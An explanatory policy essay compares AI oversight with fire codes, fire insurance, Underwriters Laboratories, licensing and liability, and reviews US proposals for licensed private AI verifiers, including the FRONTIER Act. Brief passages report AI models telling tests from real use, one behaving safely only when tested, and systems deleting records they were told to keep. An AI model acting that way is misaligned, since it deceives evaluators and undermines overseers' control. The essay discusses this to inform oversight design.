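# Fire safety, professional licensing and insurance as models for AI oversight

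## What does it mean to govern AI by comparison with something else?

AI oversight is the body of laws, tests, contracts and professional rules that governments, companies and others use to try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Most of it is new, and the people designing it borrow heavily from fire codes, laboratories that test electrical goods, licences for doctors and engineers, permits for drugs and nuclear reactors, and insurance. They argue that each of these made something dangerous safer, and that something like it could do the same for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

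In *Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined the UK regulators of medicines, food, finance, transport and energy for lessons, while granting that "there is no perfect analogue for AI". No two dangerous things are alike in every way, so that concession does little to settle whether a comparison is sound. That depends on whether the similarities support the conclusion drawn from them.

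### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general pattern. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. When the feature is a successful institution, the argument has four steps:

1. The source (city buildings, say) had a danger.
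2. An institution reduced the danger, through some mechanism.
3. The target (AI) shares the features on which the mechanism depended.
4. So a similar institution should reduce the danger in the target.

Advocates tend to state the danger, the institution and the conclusion, but in place of step 3 they offer general resemblances, such as that AI is powerful, complex and fast-spreading, and so was the other thing. Adding more of these does not help, because a resemblance can be real and still have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example that compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that lines of equal length do too.

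The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The features that the source and target share must be causally connected to the feature one wants to carry over, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to how the source works. For an institution, this means finding out what made it effective and then checking whether the new case has the same conditions. Only differences in those conditions weaken the comparison, and one can be enough to invalidate it.

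Hesse's test may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he guessed that it would also attract lightning, though he could not explain why. He was right, but he concluded only "Let the experiment be made", which is much weaker than a forecast. An analogy with an unknown mechanism can show that an idea is worth testing, and a metal rod is cheap to test.

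*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Comparing AI with an older industry is attractive here because it seems to supply the missing evidence in advance.

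Development economists know well the question of how much a policy's success in one setting shows about another. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher of science Cartwright (2012) separates the claim that a policy "works somewhere" from the claim that "it will work for us". Her main case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed young children and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh copied the design. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the programme as in those without it, although carers in the programme areas had learned more about feeding children.

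Two things had gone wrong. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of its usual share, and somebody else ate that share. And in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, while in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen, so the programme had taught people who did not control the food. Both programmes trained "mothers", but the Indian one had depended on training the person who could decide what the child ate.

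Cartwright also concludes, more hopefully, from the same reasoning that very different things can play the same causal role. This is how Galileo could study gravity with balls on a slope and Euler, a century later, could apply the same constant to cannonballs. So we can't object to comparing a language model with a building just because they look nothing alike. A later article, *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), reduces the requirement to two facts, each of which needs its own evidence: the policy can play the same causal role in both places, and the supporting factors it needs are present in the new one.

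### A short example: seat belts

Seat belts are about as well proven as any safety measure. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that they reduce the risk of death by 45 percent for people in the front seats of cars.

Comparing belted drivers with unbelted ones is not enough, because cautious people buckle up and probably also have milder crashes. Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, got round the problem by using a second person in the same car as a gauge of how bad the crash was. In its simplest form the calculation is:

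R = (belted drivers killed ÷ their passengers killed) ÷ (unbelted drivers killed ÷ their passengers killed)

The passengers in the two groups should be alike in age and belt use. Suppose that 60 belted drivers die for every 100 of their passengers who die, and 100 unbelted drivers die for every 100 of theirs. Then R is 0.6, and the belt has cut the driver's risk by 40 percent. Evans made 46 such estimates with different kinds of companions and found an average reduction of 41 percent, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

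The method works because crashes are frequent, similar and measurable. US police reported 6.18 million of them in 2024, about 17,000 a day, and 39,254 people died, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The count of fatal crashes is a full census. The physics of a body thrown forward in a car doesn't change, so a figure from the 1980s is still close to the current one.

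Some AI failures are frequent. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and with that many users even a low error rate produces many errors. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by an international group of experts, finds that the conditions that could trigger AI catastrophes remain poorly understood.

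Similar cases are harder to find in AI. A wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer and a piece of AI-written malware have little in common beyond the technology, and developers replace their models every few months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which takes clinical research and civil aviation as models for testing AI, acknowledges that its comparison is weakened because AI capabilities change so quickly that an audit before release has a moving target. Misuse of AI also differs from accidents such as car crashes because the people responsible adapt to whatever stops them.

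Bengio and colleagues find that criminal uses of AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is scarce. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Governments can at least fix this gap by setting up incident registers, much as NHTSA keeps its file of fatal crashes. Experts also disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what counts as a death.

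The seat-belt comparison therefore fits routine errors fairly well, but it fits deliberate misuse badly and is no use for a disaster that has never happened. Other comparisons may still work, because they rely on different conditions. Nuclear regulation, for example, never depended on frequent accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety", under which the developer must demonstrate beforehand that certain risks stay below a set threshold. This requires a trustworthy way to estimate risk in advance, and whether one exists for AI is a separate question.

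### Six tools that people run together

Proposals for AI often use "licensing", "certification" and "standards" interchangeably, but the three differ in who decides, when they decide, and what happens when something fails.

| Tool | Who decides | When | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: a written specification that a product or practice can be checked against | The committee, trade body or agency that writes it | Before harm | Nothing, unless a law, contract or court attaches a consequence |
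| Certification: a testing body's statement that something meets a standard | The testing body | Before sale, often with later checks | The maker loses the mark; selling may still be lawful |
| Professional licence: permission to practise an occupation | A licensing board | Before practice begins, and throughout a career | The board can suspend or remove the person |
| Permit: permission for a particular product, plant or release | A government agency | Before building, testing or release | The agency refuses or withdraws permission, and going ahead is unlawful |
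| Liability: the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused | A court, or the parties in a settlement | After harm | Whoever is responsible pays the victim |
| Insurance: a contract that moves the cost of a loss to an insurer | The insurer, in setting price and terms | Terms before harm, payment after | The insurer pays, and may then raise the price or refuse to renew |

Official names are a poor guide to how a regulatory tool works. Anyone who wants to test-fly a new aircraft in the United States needs a "special airworthiness certificate" from the Federal Aviation Administration, which is in effect a permit because the flight is unlawful without it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use powerful models internally before any public release, compares this rule with the requirement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approve a test reactor before anyone builds or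 operates it. Both rules apply before there is a product to sell. A licence to practise engineering would not satisfy either rule, because it covers the engineer and doesn't authorise any particular aircraft or reactor.

The largest division in the table is between tools that act before harm and liability, which acts afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Shavell named four factors in choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors favour different tools. Developers know their own models better than any agency does, which favours liability. But a company may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the worst harm it could do,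 and a victim of fraud may never learn which model wrote the message. Both problems favour rules. Shavell's formal model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), leads to the conclusion that using both is generally best for society, because regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits reach only some of the harm.

Insurance depends on liability more than its advocates sometimes acknowledge. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. A company that isn't liable for harm to others has no such loss to insure. Even when it is liable, insurance can weaken its incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard.

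Liability also has a gap, which Gabriel Weil, a strong supporter of liability, describes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Liability can make developers account for the risks they impose on other people, but it does little to fund safety research, whose benefits spread to everyone, including competitors who spent nothing on it.

Real industries combine these tools, so a proposal to "regulate AI like nuclear power" needs to specify which ones it would copy. Nuclear law requires permits. It also often places liability on the plant's operator alone, caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee for the rest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes how some scholars examine this arrangement as a precedent for AI disasters. Someone could reasonably support permits for AI without supporting a cap on liability.

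### Kinds of AI harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and divide malfunctions into unreliability and loss of control. The comparisons with older industries mostly concern four kinds of harm that overlap with these categories: faulty advice, misuse by people, systems acting against instructions, and catastrophe.

Faulty advice, such as a wrong diagnosis, a bad legal citation or code with a security flaw, is common. Each error usually hurts a limited number of people, and the victim can often say who supplied the system. Faulty advice is therefore the closest of the four to a defective appliance or a careless professional. The business that deployed the model may be more at fault than its developer, since many AI risks arise, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, from how a particular system functions in a particular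 setting.

An AI system may work as designed and still be misused by someone with bad intentions. Recorded cases include scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, and help with cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Unlike a fire, a person misusing AI can look for gaps in the safeguards, so locks and controls on dangerous materials are better comparisons for misuse than fire-resistant walls.

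An AI system acts against instructions when it does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for, such as deleting records it was told to keep. This kind of harm makes product testing a less apt comparison. A toaster performs the same in the laboratory as in the kitchen, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than it is for a toaster.

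Harm on a catastrophic scale, which could result from either misuse or loss of control, undermines comparisons that rely on learning from accidents. Aviation accepts that some failures will occur and invests heavily in learning from each, and *Beyond Training* (2026) considers this possible for AI as well. That approach depends on most people surviving each failure to study it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* similarly kept its aircraft and test-reactor cases out of its main argument because accidents there usually stay more local than a toxic chemical in the air and water supply. The World Internet Conference recommends quick response and containment for frequent harms. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, capability limits set in advance and a means of shutting the system down.

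Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or a gradual weakening of people's own judgement, fit none of the six tools well, because they often involve no single accident, defective unit or obvious defendant. The choice of comparison can itself hide such harms. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, gives the example of laws that treat AI as a "product". This makes product-safety law the natural way to regulate AI, but that law can miss both risks that arise during a model's development and damage to fundamental rights that nobody would describe as a consumer injury.

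## How did cities stop burning down, and what did insurers have to do with it?

In the 1850s, a fire destroyed twenty or more buildings somewhere in the United States every two or three weeks. England had about as many people, but its towns outside London had a fire of that size only once every two or three years. The Clark Center's *Disasters & Insurance* reports these figures from the historian Daniel Immerwahr. His *Capitalism and Fire in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (2024) gives the simplest explanation, which is that Americans had vast forests and built almost everything out of wood. Around 1900, fires still cost Americans eight times as much per head as they cost Europeans.

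City fires on that scale then became rare in America too. The Baltimore fire of February 1904 burned for more than thirty hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings. In *Conflagration in Baltimore*, Rhodes (2015) quotes the historian Peter Charles Hoffer, who considers it the last American fire to grow from a single source and consume a whole city centre. Atlanta had another great fire in 1917, so it is arguable exactly when such fires ended.

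Deaths fell as well, though more slowly. Babrauskas (2020), in *Fire Safety*, fitted a curve to the US records that drops from 9.13 deaths a year per 100,000 people in 1913 to 1.04 in 2018. The decline has since stopped. Using death certificates, the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Death and Injury Risk* reports a low of 1.05 deaths per 100,000 people in 2015 and a rate of 1.31 in 2023.

Fires are still common. Brearley (1916), in *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, put the American average at 1,500 a day. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes many of the country's fire standards, counted 1.39 million fires in 2024, or about 3,800 a day, in *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026). The population has more than tripled since 1916, and the two counts probably don't cover the same kinds of fire. Cities became safe largely because a fire that starts in one building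 now usually stays there, not because fires stopped breaking out.

### Keeping fires small

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet* that cities stopped burning down through the combined effect of many separate improvements.

Firefighters got more water and learned to use it better. Steam pumps, and later diesel ones, replaced hand pumps, and hoses let crews get close enough to wet the base of a fire. Hydrants then connected the hoses to the city's water supply. Engineers had to enlarge many of these systems because pipes that were adequate for households could not deliver the sudden large flow needed to fight a big fire. Cities also began to pay their crews. According to Anderson's *The Development of Municipal Fire Departments in the United States*, no American city paid its firemen in 1852, but by 1880 most cities with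 more than 10,000 people did.

Alarms became faster, which matters because a fire grows exponentially at first. If a fire doubles in size every minute, a crew that arrives five minutes late faces a fire 32 times as large. The telegraph and the telephone replaced watchmen who shouted or rang bells. Later came smoke detectors, which work even if nobody has noticed the fire. An automatic sprinkler both detects a fire and starts to put it out.

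Cities also came to have fewer open flames. Before the twentieth century people lit and heated their homes and cooked with open fire, and often left it burning overnight because it was hard to relight. Electricity eventually replaced most of these flames, but at first it increased the risk of fire because the early wiring and fittings were shoddy.

Builders switched to materials that were less likely to burn, and learned by trial and error what "fireproof" meant, as the historian Sara Wermiel describes in *The Fireproof Building*. They began with heavy masonry vaults, then used iron beams with brick arches between them, then various kinds of hollow clay block (McSwain, 2000, *Review of The Fireproof Building*). Iron doesn't burn, but it can fail in intense heat, so builders learned to protect it with materials that conduct heat poorly. Wermiel argues that government contracts and building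 codes gave engineers a reason to develop these methods, since a fireproof building cost far more than an ordinary one.

In the Baltimore fire, the contents of "fire-proof" buildings burned but the frames stood, and a row of substantial public buildings helped turn the fire away from part of the city. Wermiel, quoted by Rhodes, concludes that such buildings could help stop a conflagration, "but not if they stood as islands in a sea of firetraps". This is a strong argument for a building code, because an owner who built well was still at risk from the neighbours' buildings, and a code binds the neighbours too.

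Historians qualify this account but don't reject it. David Garrioch's *Towards a fire history of European cities* (2018) argues that the danger changed repeatedly over the centuries with the climate, trade, the forms of buildings and the ways people used flame, so modern materials did not simply remove a constant hazard. Nobody knows how much each improvement contributed. Babrauskas thinks statistics cannot answer the question and instead offers a professional judgement, crediting central heating, better housing, building codes, schooling, trained fire departments, better medical care, smoke detectors, sprinklers and less smoking. Annual US fire deaths fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to 3,005 in 2011, and Schaenman and Sondik's *Downward Trend in U.S. Fire Death Rate Has Reversed* identifies smoke alarms and stronger codes as likely causes.

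### The argument for many layers

Crawford expects AI safety, like fire safety, to come gradually from many overlapping defences. He criticises people in the field who dismiss any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable. In The Roots of Progress, he recommends accepting every measure that adds some security. He acknowledges the opposing worry that half-measures create false confidence and that some disasters may be too large to learn from.

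The history supports his main point. No single measure ended city fires, and a reformer in 1870 would have been wrong to reject hydrants because they could not save a wooden city in a high wind. The history gives less support to the idea that every layer of protection is worth having, because nobody has measured the effect of each layer separately.

Layers of protection also have to fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of three defences fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If one cause can defeat all three, it may be closer to one time in ten. Fire defences mostly fail for unrelated reasons, since a sleeping watchman does not weaken a brick wall. But in San Francisco in 1906, the earthquake that started the fires also broke the water mains, and more than 500 blocks burned. An AI model that can tell a test from real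 use could pass several different safety tests by behaving safely only when tested, so adding tests of that kind may give much less protection than adding tests that fail independently.

### What the insurers did

In 1752, Benjamin Franklin and other leading Philadelphians founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer owned by its policyholders. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*, the company surveyed each house before insuring it and charged people in riskier trades, such as chemists, more. After 1769 it refused to insure wooden houses, which encouraged people to build in brick.

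In 1781 it also stopped insuring houses with shade trees. Trees could feed a fire, and the fire equipment of the day could not reach them above one storey. The Library Company of Philadelphia traces the decision to a burning tree that had set fire to a member's house. Some members who wanted to keep their trees left and in 1784 set up a rival that insured such houses, the Mutual Assurance Company, known as the Green Tree. It stayed in business until 1997, so an insurer could evidently bear the risk.

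Something similar happened in London after a large warehouse fire in Tooley Street in 1861. Insurers raised their rates for riverside property by up to 300 percent and promised to review them only after owners divided the big warehouses into smaller compartments, as the city's fire chief had urged for years. The merchants protested and, when they got no satisfactory compromise, founded their own insurer, the Commercial Union, according to the Insurance Museum. Insurers can demand safer buildings only when customers can't get better terms elsewhere.

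American insurers tried to solve this problem by agreeing on prices, and the historian Dalit Baranoff shows in a 2008 history of the industry that greed was not their only reason. A great fire might strike a city once or twice in a generation, and a company that charged enough to prepare for one lost business to companies that didn't. As a result, the Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers in the city, and policyholders there recovered only about 40 percent of what they were owed. From the 1880s, local boards of insurance agents set minimum rates, and their members built up reserves. After the fires in Baltimore in 1904 and San Francisco in 1906, insurers paid about 90 percent of what they owed.

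Many customers saw this as a conspiracy to overcharge them. By 1906, 19 states had outlawed such agreements, but the bans had little effect because insurers set up private bureaus to publish "advisory" rates.

The agreements protected policyholders from insurers' bankruptcy, but they did much less to prevent fires. In 1904 insurers usually did not charge less for fire-resistant buildings, according to the sociologist Marc Schneiberg, whom Rhodes interviewed. One critic, the zoologist Maynard Metcalf, wrote in 1916 that private fire insurance had taken away the individual's motive to prevent fires, since a policy was simpler to buy than a fireproof building. Insurers had little reason to correct this moral hazard, and many executives saw no need for prevention, because they could raise premiums whenever losses rose.

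Some insurers did better. Financial History (2011) describes companies before the Civil War that gave discounts to owners who employed a night watchman. A few of the local boards charged extra for defects such as missing fire doors. The factory mutuals, in which manufacturers insured one another, required sprinklers and stairways separated from the factory floors. Their members had reason to be strict because each paid for the others' fires.

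The rest of the industry turned to fire prevention after 1904, when it could no longer rely on raising prices. Customers fought the large increases that followed the Baltimore and San Francisco fires, some states began to set rates themselves, and the factory mutuals were taking business away. In New York, the Merritt Committee, a legislative inquiry of 1910 and 1911, endorsed a bargain in which insurers could keep setting rates together under state supervision, while property owners and cities that reduced their hazards would pay less.

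By then the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' trade association, was already inspecting cities. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Susan Crawford and Goh, 2025) reports that the Board spent $183,635 examining 55 of them. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 cities had spent a total of $5 million on better fire defences. The Board published a model building code in 1905, and many cities adopted all or part of it.

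### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers had started earlier with electricity. In 1893 the Chicago World's Fair filled hundreds of buildings with miles of electrical wire. Its insurers were unsure how dangerous this was and considered refusing cover. They hired William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the installations. The following year Merrill opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Crawford and Goh name two insurers' associations, the Chicago Underwriting Association and the Western Insurance Union, as its first funders. Greshko (2025), writing for UL's own research institutes in *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, says equipment makers also paid for some of the early experiments.

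The laboratory started small, with three people completing 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. The National Board later became its main backer, and manufacturers began paying inspection fees for the right to use its label. These fees became the basis of the business, which matters for proposals to create a similar laboratory for AI. Between 1915 and 1923, the number of labels grew from fifty million a year to fifty million a month.

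UL is the best evidence that insurers improved fire safety. They had no loss records for a new hazard, so they paid someone to find out how products failed, and manufacturers found the resulting label worth buying. The wider claim that insurers made cities safe is harder to defend. Crawford and Goh credit much of the fall in American home fires since 1980, from over 750,000 a year to about 350,000, to work that began with the National Board and UL. But that work began long before 1980, and smoke alarms and the decline of smoking fit the dates better. Babrauskas doesn't mention insurers, although some of the codes he lists began with them. London had largely stopped having great fires by the 1830s, long before UL began testing products.

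Insurers still had a role in London, where they owned and ran the city's fire brigade until 1866, as Anderson notes. Insurers seem to have helped most when they paid for something everyone needed and nobody else was providing, such as a brigade, a laboratory or a survey of a city's water supply.

### Rules that came after the dead

Fire insurers covered buildings and goods, and for a long time safety efforts also put property first. *Review of The Fireproof Building* (Poitras, 2002) notes that nineteenth-century fireproofing aimed mainly to protect property and that tenants' safety seems not to have been a major issue. According to the New York City Fire Museum, insurers in New York created a patrol in 1835 to limit property damage at fires, and from 1854 they paid the city's first fire marshal.

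A building could survive a fire that killed the people inside. The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago had fireproof floors, roofs and partitions, but at least 581 people died when it burned in 1903. It had steps in front of the doors, fire escapes exposed to the flames, inadequate stairs from the balcony and no exit signs. Chicago then passed ordinances that dealt with each of these faults. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, a clothing factory in New York, killed 146 workers. The iron, steel and tile structure held up well, but several doors opened inward and one may have been locked. New codes redefined what counted as an adequate way out.

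The knowledge needed to write these rules already existed. McSwain records that Boston had imposed strict exit standards on many new buildings before 1900. Other cities could have copied them, but Chicago and New York acted only after many people had died.

Disasters don't always produce prompt action. The great Boston fire of 1872 showed the need for a common size of hose coupling, but when firemen from Washington reached Baltimore in 1904, their hoses still did not fit the city's hydrants. Makers had patented different diameters and screw threads to keep out competitors, and a count that year found about 600 variations across the country. In 1905 a committee of the National Fire Protection Association set a standard of 2.5 inches across with 7.5 threads to the inch for hose outlets, and 4.5 inches across with 4 threads to the inch for the larger outlets used by fire engines.

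By 1914 only 287 of some 8,000 American cities and towns conformed to the national standard, and ten years later 700 did. Seck and Evans (2004) reviewed the country's 48 largest cities a century after the Baltimore fire in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*, a study for NIST, the government's standards institute. Eighteen cities had hydrants that fully met the standard. About 40 had the standard hose outlet, and five had neither the standard hose outlet nor the standard engine outlet. Baltimore had converted, but Washington still had a non-standard engine outlet, and crews in neighbouring Maryland carried adaptors.

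A fire in Oakland, California, killed 25 people in 1991. Fire engines from other towns could not connect to Oakland's hydrants, and the city changed them only after the fire. Some other cities had also waited until after they had a great fire.

The standard hose coupling spread more slowly than the UL label, mainly because of who paid and who benefited. A manufacturer that bought the label could sell more lamps the next month. A city that replaced its hydrants paid at once and gained only if it someday needed engines from elsewhere. Adaptors also made replacing hydrants much less urgent. A common standard for reporting AI incidents could also spread slowly, because each company would bear its own costs while the benefits went mostly to others.

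### Boilers and early electricity

Writers on AI policy have also looked for lessons in steam boilers and in the first decades of electricity.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. The law required inspectors to confirm that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and it let local judges choose the inspectors. A second law, in 1852, listed the permitted boiler materials, required a water-pressure test and required pilots and engineers to have licences, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed perhaps 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

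Some critics of S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, conclude from this that an AI law should be specific, put a central expert body in charge, and cover how people use AI as well as how developers build it. The *Sultana* is good evidence for central enforcement and rules on use, because its boiler already violated the law of 1852 and it carried far too many people.

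The case for specific rules is less clear. Congress could require a pressure test because engineers knew that a weak boiler would fail it. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 was also specific, limiting self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and requiring a person with a red flag to walk in front. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, but the speed limits remained in force until 1896, when much lighter motor cars existed. Detailed rules work well when lawmakers know what separates a safe machine from a dangerous one and the machine isn't about to change.

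The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after the *Sultana* sank, to inspect boilers as well as insure them. Advocates of insurance cite it as an early example of a private insurer making a new technology safer. The claim is plausible because a trained inspector can find corrosion or a jammed safety valve before anyone is hurt. But government inspection, licensed engineers and better metal spread during the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the company.

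People interested in AI have drawn a lesson from early electricity, that accidents create an opening for regulation and anyone with a product to sell may exploit it. When overhead wires killed people in New York in the late 1880s, the city forced companies to put them underground. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to argue for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. Gas companies also encouraged the public's fears. The history supports this lesson well. The Iroquois and Triangle fires also led quickly to new rules, and the rules were good partly because the faults were so easy to see. But after the New York deaths, few people understood the technology well enough to judge Edison's claims.

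The first experts to write standards can also have a lasting influence. Insurers' rules for electrical wiring date from 1881. The national electrical code of 1897, which has been regularly revised, and the hose thread of 1905 are both still in use. That is encouraging if the first experts choose well, but it is also a reason to be careful about writing detailed AI standards while experts still disagree about what to measure.

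### What made fire governable

All these institutions relied on certain features of fire, which were their supporting factors in Cartwright's sense.

With hundreds of fires a day, insurers and engineers could learn which buildings burned and whether a change helped, but they were slow to use this information properly. New York began to require uniform figures on premiums and losses only after the Merritt inquiry, and the National Board set up an office to collect them in 1914. Insurers dealt badly with the rare, enormous fires for which they had few records. In 1835, one fire in New York bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers, and companies were still charging too little when Chicago burned in 1871.

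The causes of fire disasters were visible. After the Baltimore fire, engineers and architects walked through the ruins to see which floors and frames had held. Anyone could understand the danger of a door that opened the wrong way. Greshko relates that in 1903 an inventor brought a home-made gas generator to UL and challenged the staff to find a fault in it. A moderate test blew it to pieces and covered him in plaster, and he left convinced.

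Because the physics of fire does not change, knowledge accumulated and a good rule stayed good for decades. A brick wall that stopped a fire in 1904 would stop the same fire today. Since about 1970, furniture has contained more plastic, which can burn faster than older materials, and builders have turned to lighter construction, but both changes came slowly enough for code writers to respond.

Fire damage was local, so even after the worst fires, other cities had engines to send, money to lend and time to learn from what had happened. Damage has never been guaranteed to stay local, and it is less likely to do so where towns meet dry forest and brush. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 destroyed more than 15,000 structures, nearly as many as Chicago lost in 1871. Insurance, more than anything else, depended on damage staying local. After 1835, companies began to spread their policies over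 many cities so that a single fire could not ruin them, which worked only because large cities burned one at a time.

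## Could independent laboratories certify AI as they certify electrical goods?

Several American legislatures are trying to create for AI something like what Underwriters Laboratories (UL) became for electrical goods, a private tester whose judgement other people rely on. The usual name for such a body is an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Most of the proposals follow the same five steps:

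1. The government sets the safety outcome it wants, without prescribing how to achieve it.
2. It licenses private verifiers that can show they have the skill and independence to judge whether a company has achieved it.
3. An AI developer hires one of these verifiers and pays its fees.
4. The verifier examines the developer's models and procedures and reports what it finds.
5. The government withdraws the licence of any verifier whose work turns out to be poor.

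The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The name refers to the market in which verifiers compete for developers' business. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

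Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, explains the shared reasoning behind proposals for private verifiers before arguing against those proposals. Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Private verifiers work more closely with the technology, and competition should push them to improve their methods. Fathom makes the same case for the main federal bill, which would let verifiers refine their own tests instead of writing one testing method into law.

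### A federal bill and four states

That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on bigger companies.

A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check each year whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. A company that fully followed a weak framework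 would therefore pass the audit but should fail the verifier's assessment.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan of its tests and methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Once hired, it could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the proposed fixes are adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

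A bad report would not by itself stop a release, so the scheme is weaker than a permit. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or misleads the government, but none for receiving a poor assessment. The scheme also differs from UL certification because the verifier awards no mark that a customer could look for. Manufacturers wanted UL's label because it helped them sell lamps, while AI developers would hire verifiers mainly to comply with the law.

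The bill has not advanced far. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the details of the July text may change. Any version will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

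OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a federal law. In June it published a blueprint that would write several states' AI laws into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also override states, barring them from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

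Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, still praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Purser also noted that the bill overrides less state law than the draft it replaced, but wanted further improvements.

Four states already have laws on the subject. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, describes three of them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and Weil describes Connecticut's.

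| State | What the law does | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication | Developers commission the audits |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Begins setting standards for verifiers and creates a state registry of AI auditors | Unregistered auditors must stop covered work from 2029 |
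| Connecticut | Lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years | The department chooses the verifiers |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Orders a commission to study the licensing of verifiers | Legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027 |

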